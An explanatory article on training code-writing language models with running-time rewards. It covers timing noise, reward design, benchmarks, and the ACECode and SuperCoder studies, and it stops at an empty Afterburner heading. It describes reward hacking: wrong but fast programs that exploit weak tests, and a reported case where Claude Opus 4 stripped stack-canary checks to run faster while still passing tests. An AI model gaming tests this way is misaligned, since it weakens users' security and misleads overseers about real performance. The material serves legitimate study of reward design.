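# Running time as a reward: training language models to write fast and correct code

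## How running time becomes a training reward

Developers train large language models to write computer programs, and much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, an automatic check scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring programs more likely. Correctness is easy to score because a program either produces the right outputs or does not. But if the score is based only on outputs, two programs with identical outputs get the same score, even if one takes a hundred times as long.

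Researchers have therefore tried to include running time in the score. Since 2023, they have tried this on code ranging from short competition programs to kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. Running time has proved much harder to reward than correctness. It varies between runs, it barely differs between efficient and inefficient programs on small inputs, and a program can often finish fastest by skipping the work it was supposed to do.

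### Rewarding programs that pass their tests

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers. For code, the training system picks a problem, for instance "count how many pairs of equal numbers a list contains". The model writes several answers, called rollouts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. The system runs each answer on hidden tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. The tests are inputs with known correct outputs that the model never sees. A program that passes every test gets a high reward, say +1, and one that fails any test gets −1.

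A training algorithm, usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in this field, uses those rewards to update the model. GRPO compares rollouts for the same problem by giving each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. The model becomes more likely to write a program again if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update. Common versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes its size but not its sign.

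Suppose the model writes four programs for the pair-counting problem. Program A goes through the list once and keeps a tally of each value. Program B sorts the list first, and program C compares every number with every other. Program D always prints zero.

| Program | Correct? | Speed | Pass/fail reward | Advantage | Reward for correct and fast | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | fast | +1 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
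| B | yes | middling | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C | yes | slow | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| D | no | very fast | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Under the pass/fail reward, the group's average is 0.5, and A, B and C all get the same positive advantage. The model learns to avoid printing zero but not to write faster code. If only programs that are both correct and fast earn +1, the average falls to −0.5 and only A gets a positive advantage.

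The second reward can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If the model had not happened to write A, all four rewards would have been −1, so the average would also have been −1 and every advantage zero. A zero-advantage group doesn't change the model. With the pass/fail reward, the model would still have learned something from the same programs, since some were right and one was wrong. When a problem is too easy, every program succeeds and the model again learns nothing. A speed requirement makes success rarer, so on hard problems it tends to produce more groups in which every program fails.

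### Measuring correctness and speed

Correctness scores for code usually take the form pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs succeeds, averaged over all problems. pass@1 describes a user who takes the model's first answer. pass@10 describes one who can try ten and keep the best. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, sample 20 programs per problem and estimate both from the same sample. If m of n programs succeed, then

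pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n all fail. With one success among 20 programs, pass@1 is 5 per cent and pass@10 is 50 per cent, so a model can look poor on the first measure while having a usable answer somewhere in its output.

The reward for speed is based on wall-clock time, the real time between the start and end of a run, including delays the program did not cause. When there is an older program to compare with, the natural measure is speedup, the old running time divided by the new. If program C takes 6 seconds on a long list and program A takes half a second, A has a speedup of 12 over C.

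A program written from scratch has no older version to compare it with. Competitive-programming sites offer a substitute, because hundreds of people may have submitted correct solutions to the same problem. Running all of those solutions on the same tests ranks them by speed, and the new program's percentile rank is its place in that ranking. Chambon and colleagues count from the fast end, so a program at the 10th percentile is among the fastest tenth. Some benchmarks count from the slow end, which makes a higher number better.

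### Correct code is often slow

Models that solve most problems correctly do much worse once speed counts. Chambon and colleagues collect two results from 2025. On Venus, a benchmark that compares running times with those of human solutions, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 89.1 per cent of problems on the first attempt but scored 56.9 on the speed percentile, where higher is better. On BigO(Bench), Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 70.0 per cent to 43.5 per cent when its programs also had to belong to the best complexity class. A complexity class describes how running time grows with the size of the input. Doubling the length of the list roughly doubles the work of program A and quadruples that of program C, and a faster machine does not remove that difference.

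Both benchmarks use self-contained problems. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses large existing code bases, with 498 tasks from nine Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. In each task, an agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands, receives the library's code and a slow script. It has to make the script faster without breaking the library's tests. Its score, called the speedup ratio, is its speedup divided by the speedup from a human expert's actual edit. If the expert made the script 5 times as fast and the agent 1.2 times, the ratio is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. A patch that fails the tests counts as no speedup. Ma and Reddi (2026), in *SWE-fficiency*, a shorter account of the benchmark, point out that pass/fail scoring would count a tenfold improvement and a 1.1-fold one equally as successes.

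Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 81 per cent of these tasks. Chambon and colleagues report that it achieved 4.1 per cent of the expert speedup, but the 2026 conference version of the benchmark paper gives 11.6 per cent. The lower figure may come from an earlier version. The best model in the conference paper, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 22.5 per cent. Ma and Reddi report that the agents chose a different file or function from the expert about 71 per cent of the time and tended to stop at the first small gain.

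The headline ratio makes the gap look wider than it is on a typical task. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited the public results up to 30 April 2026 in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* Claude Opus 4.5 still led with 0.225, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.157 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.155. The benchmark averages its ratios with a harmonic mean (the number of tasks divided by the sum of the inverted ratios), which is dominated by very small values. If a model matches the expert on three tasks but has a ratio of 0.01 on a fourth, its average is 4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 100), or about 0.04. Chen and colleagues found that the ten worst tasks carried 58.5 to 82.8 per cent of the weight in a model's score. The median ratio was 0.858 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.006 for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 about matched the expert on the middle task.

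Better tools bring models closer to expert performance. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 the output of a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, and had it improve its patch up to five times. On a 100-task subset of SWE-fficiency, the share of patches that matched the expert rose from 26 per cent with an ordinary agent set-up to 74 per cent. The subset has no hidden speed tests, so the same script guided the improvements and produced the score. Company figures are even harder to interpret. SemiAnalysis lists 34.8 per cent for the model MiniMax M3, but MiniMax obtained that score in an internal run with its own sandbox settings and a different agent program, so it is not directly comparable with the official results.

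By spring 2026, the strongest agents matched experts on about half of these repository tasks and failed badly on a few. These agents started from working code and could time their changes before submitting them. A model that writes a program from scratch in a single answer has to choose the algorithm, data structures and details of the code without being able to time any of them.

### The Meta FAIR study

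Chambon and colleagues study that one-shot setting, in which a model reads a problem and writes one Python program without running it. The five authors work at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and at the French institutions Inria and Université Paris Dauphine. They published the study on 29 July 2026. They chose competitive programming because its tests take little compute to run and many human solutions are available. The experiments use Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and CWM 32B, a code model from Meta. Training runs for 10,000 updates on about 1,000 problems, with 16 rollouts each time a problem comes up. They test the models on another 302 problems.

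The main scores combine correctness with percentile rank. A program counts at p50 only if it is correct and ranks in the fastest half of the human reference solutions. The p30 and p10 scores raise the speed requirement to the fastest 30 and 10 per cent, while p100 requires only correctness. A program's rank is based on its average place over several tests with large inputs.

The pair-counting problem has 200 human solutions on file. Program A ranks 16th in speed, at the 8th percentile, and counts under all four scores. Program B, at the 40th percentile, counts at p100 and p50. Program C, at the 85th, counts only at p100. Program D is faster than every human solution but is incorrect, so it counts under none of the scores. For this problem, pass@1 is 75 per cent at p100, 50 per cent at p50, and 25 per cent at both p30 and p10.

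After ordinary pass/fail training, the three models scored as follows on the test problems (pass@1, in per cent):

| Model | p100 | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5 | 18.0 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8 | 21.1 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| CWM 32B | 69.8 | 30.7 | 13.7 | 3.3 |

Some of the fall from left to right is built into the measure. If a model's correct programs were as fast as a random draw from the human solutions, half of them would count at p50 and a tenth at p10. Dividing the scores shows that the models do worse. Of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct programs, 41 per cent reached the fastest half of human solutions and about 4 per cent the fastest tenth. For CWM 32B, the shares are 44 and 5 per cent. CWM solves far more problems than Qwen, but its correct solutions are hardly faster relative to the human ones.

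More pass/fail training brought no sign of a gain in speed either. Between updates 1,000 and 10,000, Qwen 2.5 32B's p100 score rose from 49.2 to 54.8 per cent, while its p50 score fell from 22.2 to 21.1 per cent. The p50 drop is small enough that it could be chance.

### Four links between a stopwatch and a faster model

The obvious remedy is to reward correct programs more the faster they run. Chambon and colleagues tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, using the tests that came with the problems. Two ways of converting seconds into reward gave p50 scores of 18.9 and 18.0 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent without any reward for speed.

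They trace such failures to four successive steps between running the program and updating the model: the tests, the timer, the reward and the optimiser. A fault in any one can spoil the result, and improving the other three will not make up for it.

Tests must catch wrong programs and make correct ones run long enough for differences in speed to show. If no test list for the pair-counting problem contains a repeated number, program D passes by returning zero, and its running time is very short. If every list holds twenty numbers, A and C both finish almost immediately, and chance determines which one is measured as faster.

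Measured times for the same program have to be roughly the same on every run, but other work on the machine can slow the program down. Timing errors affect the ranking, so training then pushes the model towards whichever program ran when the machine was less busy.

Even with accurate times, the reward has to combine speed with correctness so that speed never makes up for a wrong answer. Simply adding a correctness score and a speed score doesn't work, because program D would get full credit for speed despite being wrong. Rewarding only programs that are both correct and fast solves this, but it treats the correct programs B and C the same as D.

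The last part of the training system is the optimiser, here GRPO, which turns rewards into changes to the model. It receives fewer successes than under pass/fail training, so there are more zero-advantage groups, and part of the difference between the remaining rewards is timing error. *Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation*, a 2026 conference paper on a similar set-up, likewise says that weak tests, noisy timings and sparse rewards can together make a fast but wrong program look attractive.

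The best configuration in the Meta study made changes at all four links. It raised the p50 score of Qwen 2.5 7B from 18.0 to 31.3 per cent and that of CWM 32B from 30.7 to 50.4 per cent, and neither model's p100 score fell.

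## Timing the same program twice

Two runs of the same program on the same input rarely take exactly the same time. The operating system may pause one run to let another program use the processor, or an earlier run may have left useful data in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory.

### Identical programs, different times

Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) built PIE, the dataset in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, from more than 77,000 pairs of C++ programs. In each pair, a programmer had submitted a solution to a competition problem and later a faster one. The researchers wanted only pairs in which the later program cut the running time by more than 10 per cent. The programs came from the CodeNet archive, but the running times listed there were inconsistent. Two submissions with the same code and environment had listed times that differed by a factor of 2.44.

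They then checked whether Hyperfine, a dedicated benchmarking tool, would do better. They used it to time 500 "pairs" in which both programs were the same, so every speedup should have been 1. The mean was 1.12, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5 per cent of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91. Later papers tend to quote the 1.91 figure, which describes only the most extreme pairs rather than a typical error.

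The mean speedup is above 1 partly because it is an average of ratios. If a program takes one second in one run and two in the other, the speedup is 2 or 0.5 depending on which run comes first, and those two numbers average 1.25. Even so, a speedup of 1.12 is a 10.7 per cent cut in running time, so a pair of identical programs with the average measured speedup would have passed the 10 per cent filter for PIE.

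Choosing the fastest of several programs makes the timing error worse. Researchers often sample eight programs per problem and report the fastest correct one. If all eight are identical, they are just reporting the shortest of eight noisy timings. Reinforcement learning with a speed reward repeats this selection at every update.

### Replacing the clock

Shypula and colleagues timed their programs in gem5, software that simulates a processor in detail, instead of on real hardware. They set it to imitate Intel's Skylake design. A deterministic program takes the same simulated time on every run, however busy the computer running the simulator is. The method also works for processors the researchers do not own.

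Simulation takes a lot of computing time, and labelling the programs required more than 42.8 million simulations. The researchers stopped each simulation after two minutes and removed the tests that caused many timeouts, although long-running tests are often the best at separating efficient algorithms from inefficient ones. They note that a different time limit could change the results. The simulated Skylake processor is also only a model, so its times may not match those of the machine that eventually runs the code.

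Timing programs in the gem5 simulator is practical for a fixed benchmark. *ECO* (2025), a later study of code optimisation, still does this for 255 slow programs from PIE, with ten tests each. Training, however, produces new programs at every update. With 16 rollouts and about 120 optimisation tests per problem, roughly the numbers in the Meta study, each pass over a single problem would take about 1,920 simulations.

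Counting the instructions that a program executes is much cheaper. Peng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *COFFE*, a benchmark for efficient code, start from a textbook equation:

CPU time = number of instructions × clock cycles per instruction × length of a clock cycle.

They attribute the first factor to the program and the other two to the machine. If another process interrupts the program, the running time grows but the program's instruction count does not. On Linux, the standard tool perf can read the count.

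Peng and colleagues ran human solutions from four problem sets 12 times each and dropped each solution's highest and lowest measurements. The table gives the standard deviation of the other ten as a percentage of their mean, and the correlation between instruction count and running time.

| Problem set | Spread of running time | Spread of instruction count | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 5.65% | 0.005% | 1.00 |
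| MBPP | 5.31% | 0.004% | 1.00 |
| Code Contests | 2.37% | 0.003% | 0.99 |
| APPS | 2.47% | 0.003% | 0.96 |

The instruction count varies roughly a thousand times less between runs than the measured running time. But a reward based on it would miss some differences in speed. The number of cycles per instruction depends on the program as well as the machine. A program that reads memory in order keeps the processor supplied with data, while one that jumps around in memory can execute about as many instructions but spend much of its time waiting for data. A program that divides its work among four processor cores may also finish sooner without executing fewer instructions.

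The high correlations suggest that this matters little for simple, self-contained problems, where the choice of algorithm has the largest effect. But the counts could still put many programs of similar speed in the wrong order, because a few very slow programs can be enough to produce a correlation near 1. A program's count also changes from one machine to another, so Peng and colleagues compare each program only with human solutions counted on the same machine.

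*Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) uses instruction counts in a training reward to avoid scheduling noise. Chambon and colleagues decided against instruction counts because they diverge from wall-clock time. They measured wall-clock time instead and tried to control the measurement error.

### Repeating the run

The usual way to reduce timing error is to run a program many times. Performance engineers commonly recommend at least 30 runs, but several benchmarks for efficient code use far fewer. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined four of them. The original measurements used one run in EffiBench and Mercury, five in EvalPerf and six in Enamel. Each benchmark supplies an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one for every task. Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on 1,538 tasks and found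 a statistically significant improvement in only 94 (6.11 per cent).

They then read 308 of the undecided pairs. In 99, the supposedly faster program contained no change that should affect its speed. One from Mercury only reordered its conditional statements, so the speed difference behind its label was probably noise. The other 209 contained plausible improvements, but the test inputs exercised them too little for any number of repetitions to show them clearly. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of 1,345 previously undecided tasks showed a significant difference.

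*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks language models by the performance of their code, times each solution by calling it repeatedly on the same input for 1.5 seconds. It ignores the first 30 per cent of that time, while caches fill and just-in-time compilers, which translate code as it runs, reach a steady state. It then counts the calls completed in the remaining time. The timing is done on separate machines that run no language models.

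Such careful measurement is hard to do during training, because thirty repetitions would turn the 1,920 executions for one visit to a problem into 57,600. A training system can instead run a program on many different test inputs and combine the results. This works only if the timing errors on individual tests are not too large compared with the differences in speed.

### Fixed delays and short tests

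Chambon and colleagues describe the time measured on one test with a simple model:

observed time = true time × (1 + m) + a.

The delay from the multiplicative noise m grows with the length of the run. If the processor slows down and a run takes 10 per cent longer, m is 0.1. The additive noise a is a delay that adds the same number of milliseconds to short and long runs, for instance while the system starts the program or switches between processes.

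Suppose one program takes 20 per cent longer than another, and a delay of 50 milliseconds (ms) hits the faster one.

| | Faster program, true time | Slower program, true time | Faster program, with delay | Program that appears faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 0.10 s | 0.12 s | 0.15 s | the slower one |
| Long test | 3.00 s | 3.60 s | 3.05 s | the faster one |

The delay is two and a half times the real difference on the short test, but only a twelfth of it on the long test. Longer tests don't help in this way with multiplicative noise. If the faster program runs 25 per cent slower than usual, it takes 0.125 s on the short test and 3.75 s on the long one, and is measured as the slower program on both.

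Chambon and colleagues used the model to simulate two kinds of problem. The first resembles those in LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, and has 35 tests that typically take 0.1 s. The second resembles their own training problems, for which they had generated tests with large inputs, and has 122 tests that typically take 2.7 s. In each simulated comparison, one program is about 20 per cent slower than the other on average. The gap varies between tests, so even without measurement error the slower program runs faster on about one test in six.

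Two ways of picking the faster program were compared. The first sets a fixed time limit, and one program beats the other if it stays below the limit on every test and the other does not. The second picks the program that is faster on more tests.

With additive noise on the short tests, the time limit did little better than guessing, while the test-by-test comparison found the faster program clearly more often than chance. On the long tests, both methods worked over a much wider range of noise, although the test-by-test comparison remained more accurate. The simulation favoured the time limit, because most comparisons used the best possible limit, chosen after seeing the results, whereas a real training system has to set the limit in advance.

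The time limit is fragile because the verdict depends on the slowest test. Suppose the faster program needs 0.26 s for its slowest test and the slower program needs 0.31 s. A limit of 0.28 s separates them, but at 0.2 s both fail and at 0.5 s both pass. Even with the 0.28 s limit, a 50 ms delay on its slowest test makes the faster program fail. Adding tests provides more information but also creates more chances for a delay to push a run over the limit.

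In a test-by-test comparison, the same delay changes the result of only one test. If noise lowers the faster program's chance of winning each test to 60 per cent, the faster program still wins a majority of 35 tests about 89 per cent of the time, and a majority of 122 tests about 98 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the errors on different tests are independent. If the machine is busy during all of one program's tests, the errors all make that program look slower and no longer cancel out.

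The real training problems are less favourable than the simulated ones. The median optimisation test in the training set takes 0.099 s, compared with the simulated 2.7 s, and only 6.9 per cent take more than a second. A fixed disturbance of 53 ms would make up at least half of the measured time in 52.4 per cent of runs on the new tests, compared with 75.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The simulation therefore shows what long tests can achieve, but much of the useful signal from the real tests comes from a minority of slow runs.

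Results on LiveCodeBench show that time limits can be weak at separating models. Chambon and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen 2.5 7B with different rewards and scored them under progressively tighter limits. At the tightest limit, the scores ranged only from 29.6 to 30.6 per cent. The researchers therefore compare models on LiveCodeBench by how often one model's program beats another's.

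### Timing on the training machines

For ordinary pass/fail training, Chambon and colleagues run the tests in a local sandbox, on the same machines that generate the rollouts and hold the model. Delays there rarely change the result because the time limit is generous, but when the reward includes running time, any delay can change it.

The same program ranked differently from run to run when it was timed repeatedly in the local sandbox and compared each time with the same human solutions. Across 23 problems and 425 reruns, a program's best and worst ranks were 41.2 percentile points apart on average and 73.7 points apart in the worst case. These are ranges over about 18 runs per problem, so a typical change from one run to the next is smaller. The standard deviation averaged 11.0 points.

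That is still too much for a reward based on rank. Program B from the pair-counting example has a true rank at the 40th percentile. If its measured rank follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 points, about 18 per cent of runs place it among the fastest 30 per cent and another 18 per cent outside the fastest half. The researchers made these measurements outside training, and the extra load during training would probably have increased the error.

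The alternative was a service on a separate cluster of processors. It gives each sandbox its own processor cores and 1 gigabyte of memory, and stops every test after 10 seconds. When Chambon and colleagues ran programs for 33 problems about 20 times each on this service, the standard deviation of the rank averaged 2.1 points. At that level of error, program B would almost never cross either boundary. Single measurements had a typical spread of about 9 per cent, but much of that error averaged out over the many tests.

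Local times would still be usable if they differed from the isolated service's times in some regular way, such as always being half as long. Chambon and colleagues looked for such a rule in 36,660 pairs of local and isolated times, each pair for the same program on the same test. They tried four formulas for predicting the isolated time from the local one: multiplying by a constant, multiplying by a constant and adding another, a power law, and a polynomial. They fitted each formula to all the problems but one, then predicted the times for the problem left out. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. All four formulas had a negative R², between −0.057 and −0.360, so guessing the average would have been more accurate.

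A formula cannot reliably convert a local time into the time the isolated service would give, because the local time depends on the machine's load at that moment as well as on the code. A program that takes 0.1 s on the service might take anything from 0.05 s to several seconds on a busy machine. This extra variation can also make a problem look more useful for training than it is. Chambon and colleagues use a problem for speed training only if the average human running time varies widely enough from one optimisation test to another. With local timing, 81.1 per cent of problems met that condition, compared with 48.2 per cent on the service. A faster machine alone would not explain the difference, because it would shorten all the times in proportion and leave their relative spread unchanged.

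The choice of sandbox reversed which version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored higher. Under a limit of 0.1 s per test, the model solved 0.28 per cent of problems after ordinary training and 0.56 per cent after speed training when its programs ran in the isolated service. The same programs scored 14.09 and 11.20 per cent in the local sandbox. The service percentages are so small that they are weak evidence about which version is better, but they show how much the two timing methods differ.

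Chambon and colleagues also tried to train with the local sandbox. Of eight runs, only the one without optimisation tests finished. The other seven were meant to last 5,000 updates but crashed after 160 to 1,620, mainly because the tests and the model competed for memory. The researchers acknowledge that running fewer tests at once or using larger machines might have prevented some of the crashes.

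Those failures show that the local set-up was impractical at this scale, but they don't show how its timing errors would have affected a model that completed training. A cleaner experiment would add known amounts of error to otherwise reliable times and train a model at each level. Chambon and colleagues say they did not have time for this experiment, so how much timing error the training can tolerate is still unknown.

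### Failures of the isolated service

A remote service sometimes returns no usable result, and even rare failures add up when each program has many tests. If a test fails for technical reasons with probability f, the chance that at least one of n tests fails is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If tests fail independently at a rate of one in a thousand, a program with 150 tests has a 13.9 per cent chance of at least one failure. Discarding every affected program would waste data and remove more programs from problems with many tests.

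Chambon and colleagues first retry the test on the service. If the retry fails, they run the test in the local sandbox but never use the local time. For a correctness test, they keep only the verdict. For an optimisation test, they record a success as a timeout with the maximum time of 10 seconds. Otherwise, a program that used too much memory for the service might finish quickly on a larger training machine and earn an undeserved reward for speed.

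On average, the system needed this local fallback for about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of rollouts, but the failures came in bursts. During the worst burst, which lasted about 80 updates, the service handled as few as 54.3 per cent of rollouts without local help, and the average reward fell from 0.34 to 0.02. The service reported almost no errors at the time but returned many inconclusive results, so a monitor that counted only errors would have missed the burst.

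### Correcting for drift

Even a reliable service changes over time, as its operators install new software, move it to other processors or give it more work. The ranking compares new programs with human solutions, and a single problem can have more than 3,000 of these. Running them all again for every rollout would take too much computation, so Chambon and colleagues store the solutions' running times. If the service has changed since those times were measured, they are no longer comparable with the times of new programs.

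To measure the drift, the researchers reran the human solutions to 33 problems, about 20 times each. The stored times had a rank correlation of only 0.54 with the fresh ones, where 1 means the same order. For 29 of the 33 problems the error had the same direction, with an average size of 19.6 percentile points. The researchers then looked for a formula that converts stored times into current ones, again testing it on problems left out of the fit.

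| Correction | R² on left-out problems | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a constant | 0.900 | 54.0 ms |
| Power law | 0.780 | 80.0 ms |
| Multiply by a constant and add another | 0.993 | 13.9 ms |
| Quadratic polynomial | 0.994 | 13.7 ms |

The polynomial is barely better than the linear formula, so they chose the simpler one:

corrected time = 0.6306 × stored time + 0.0529 s.

A stored time of 1 s becomes 0.68 s, while one of 0.05 s becomes 0.084 s. The newer service ran the programs faster but added a fixed overhead of about 53 ms to each test. The two effects cancel out at about 0.14 s. A single scaling factor cannot describe this change, because it would shorten the short times as well.

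The correction changes where a newly timed program ranks among the human solutions on a test. It keeps the human solutions themselves in the same order, because a longer stored time always becomes a longer corrected time. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.54 to 0.96.

Some bias remained after the linear correction. Chambon and colleagues placed one model-written program per problem in the human rankings. With fresh human times, the average position was the 48.3rd percentile. Uncorrected stored times put it at the 67.9th, which made the programs look too slow, and the linear correction put it at the 39.4th, which made them look too fast. The correction therefore cut the error in the average position from about 20 points to 9. Multiplying by a constant instead gave the 86.4th percentile, which was worse than no correction.

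The formula also needs updating. In a later round of measurements on the same 33 problems, the multiplier was almost unchanged at 0.6243, but the added constant had fallen from 53 to 38 ms. This 15 ms difference is negligible for a program that runs for several seconds, but it matters for scores such as p10, which compare a program with the fastest human solutions, many of which finish in a fraction of a second.

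## First rewards for correct and fast code: ACECode, SuperCoder and Afterburner

Before the Meta study, other groups had trained language models on running time, measuring it in simpler ways. Three of these projects appeared between December 2024 and May 2025. ACECode trained models to write Python programs from a problem description, SuperCoder trained them to speed up a compiler's output, and Afterburner trained them to revise a program over several rounds.

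### ACECode: matching the fastest human

*ACECode* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) trained four open code models with 6.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each model reads a problem from the programming site LeetCode and writes one Python solution. The problems come from EffiBench, which supplied one human solution for each. Those solutions were not always fast, because some programmers had put readability or low memory use first. The researchers therefore collected up to 15 popular solutions per problem, ran them all and kept the fastest as the reference. This left 797 problems, and they used four fifths of them for training.

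The reward depends on how far a program gets:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −0.5 |
| Compiles but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | 0.5 + 0.5 × min((reference time / program time)^k, 1) |

The exponent k sets how quickly the reward falls as the program gets slower. With k = 1, a correct program receives 1 if it is at least as fast as the reference, 0.75 if it takes twice as long and 0.55 if it takes ten times as long. A wrong program receives no reward for speed, a rule known as a correctness gate, so even the slowest correct program scores at least 0.8 more than a wrong one.

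To reduce timing errors, Yang and colleagues averaged repeated runs and excluded the time Python takes to import libraries. They also timed the generated program and the reference solution one after the other on the same machine, so a long slowdown affects both and hardly changes the ratio of their running times. A short interruption can still affect only one of them.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is older than GRPO. PPO trains a second model to predict rewards and bases a program's advantage on how its reward compares with that prediction, rather than with a group average, as in GRPO.

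All four models improved in correctness and speed. The last two columns cover only problems that a model solved both before and after training.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | Change in typical running time | Solutions that became faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 | 41.94% | 46.77% | −4.98% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 44.44% | 48.41% | −0.52% | 61.2% |
| WaveCoder | 42.86% | 43.65% | −10.86% | 65.4% |
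| Magicoder | 49.21% | 56.35% | −7.69% | 67.9% |

The gains in correctness in the paper's abstract, 1.84 to 14.51 per cent, are relative. In percentage points, they range from 0.8 to 7.1. The abstract's range for the share of solutions that became faster, 65 to 72 per cent, leaves out DeepSeekCoder's 61.2 per cent.

The samples are small. The percentages suggest a test set of about 125 problems, so WaveCoder's gain in correctness is one extra problem and Magicoder's is nine. The speed comparison covers fewer problems, probably around 50 per model. If speed had not really changed, a share as high as DeepSeekCoder's would occur by chance in 5 to 10 per cent of samples of 50 problems.

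The programs also typically ran in about a millisecond, so a 5 per cent gain is roughly 0.05 ms. With such short runs, the trained models may have improved more than the measurements show. WaveCoder, which had the slowest code, gained the most speed, while DeepSeekCoder, which had the fastest, gained the least. Yang and colleagues suggest that models whose code was already fast had less room to improve.

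The researchers also trained the same models with instruction tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the reference solution word by word. They also compared ACECode with a method from the PIE project, which labels human programs with a speed score from 1 to 10 during training and asks for a "10/10" program when the model is in use. ACECode's pass@1 was up to 51 per cent higher than that of instruction tuning and up to 14 per cent higher than that of the PIE method, again in relative terms.

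### SuperCoder: beating a compiler

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into assembly code, a readable form of the instructions that a processor executes. Good compilers also make the code run faster. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could further speed up the assembly code that gcc, a widely used compiler, produces at its highest optimisation setting.

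Wei and colleagues built a dataset of 8,072 C programs from competition submissions and set aside 200 for evaluation. The assembly versions average about 130 lines. Earlier work on this task, known as superoptimisation, had mostly dealt with loop-free programs of 2 to 15 instructions, for which software can prove that the old and new versions are equivalent. Wei and colleagues did not require such a proof and instead used about nine tests per program. They generated the expected outputs by running the original program, so new code counts as correct if it behaves like the original, including any mistakes.

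The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the main training algorithm was again PPO. The reward has two cases:

- 0 if the code does not compile or fails any test;
- the speedup over the compiler's version if it passes every test.

Copying the compiler's code therefore earns a reward of about 1, and code that runs twice as fast earns 2. A correct program that takes 25 per cent longer than the baseline still earns 0.8.

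In their published results, Wei and colleagues count a failed or slower program as a speedup of 1, which is reasonable because a user could keep the compiler's version. But the resulting average mixes correctness and speed. To separate them, the last column below shows how fast the passing programs must have been to produce the published average.

| Model | Passes all tests | Average speedup | Implied speedup of passing programs |
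|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, before training | 61.4% | 1.10 | about 1.2 |
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46 | about 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43 | about 1.8 |

If training had raised only the pass rate, the average speedup would have risen from 1.10 to about 1.15. Most of SuperCoder's gain therefore came from faster code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which had no special training for this task, wrote faster code than SuperCoder when it succeeded, but it failed about half the time.

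Some of Opus's improvements are real. One C program counted the 1s in a binary number with a loop, which gcc kept but Opus replaced with a single processor instruction. Other changes are more doubtful. Wei and colleagues sampled eight Opus programs per task, kept the best and classified the changes. In roughly a quarter of the tasks, Opus had removed the stack canary, a check that detects when a program overwrites memory it should leave alone. Ordinary test inputs never trigger that check, so the code still passes the tests without it and does slightly less work.

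Wei and colleagues also compared their own model's reward with an alternative, which penalised code that did not compile, gave partial credit for passing some of the tests and added the speedup only once all tests passed. The comparison comes from an earlier version of the paper, which reports slightly different figures for the final model.

| Reward | Passes all tests | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
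| No training | 61.0% | 1.10 |
| Partial credit for some tests | 94.5% | 1.38 |
| Speedup, only if all tests pass | 96.0% | 1.47 |

The difference in correctness is three programs out of 200, which could easily be chance. The difference in speed is larger. Changing the weight of the speedup in the partial-credit reward had almost no effect. The researchers explain that the untrained model already passed all the tests 61 per cent of the time, so it did not need partial credit to find correct programs. That explanation would not apply to problems that a model almost never solves, where partial credit may be the only way to tell attempts apart.

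Speed is easier to measure here than in one-shot Python generation. The compiler supplies a reproducible baseline for every program, so there is no need to collect and rank human solutions. The old and new versions can run on the same machine with the same inputs. Compiled code also runs directly on the processor, whereas every Python run includes the interpreter's startup time.

Even with a fixed baseline, timing noise can still inflate the published score, because any speedup below 1 is counted as 1. Suppose a program identical to the baseline has a measured speedup of about 1.1 in one run and 0.9 in the next. The average is 1, but counting the 0.9 as 1 raises it to 1.05. Small scores, such as the untrained model's 1.10, may partly reflect this effect. SuperCoder's gains are too large and too widespread to be explained this way. In the earlier version of the paper, the median speedup was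 1.42 and three quarters of the programs reached at least 1.21.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised SuperCoder's average speedup from 1.46 to 1.59 but lowered its pass rate from 95.0 to 90.5 per cent. Wei and colleagues warn that the model may have learned features of the training machine, such as its cache size, so the gains could shrink on other hardware.

### Afterburner: revising over several rounds

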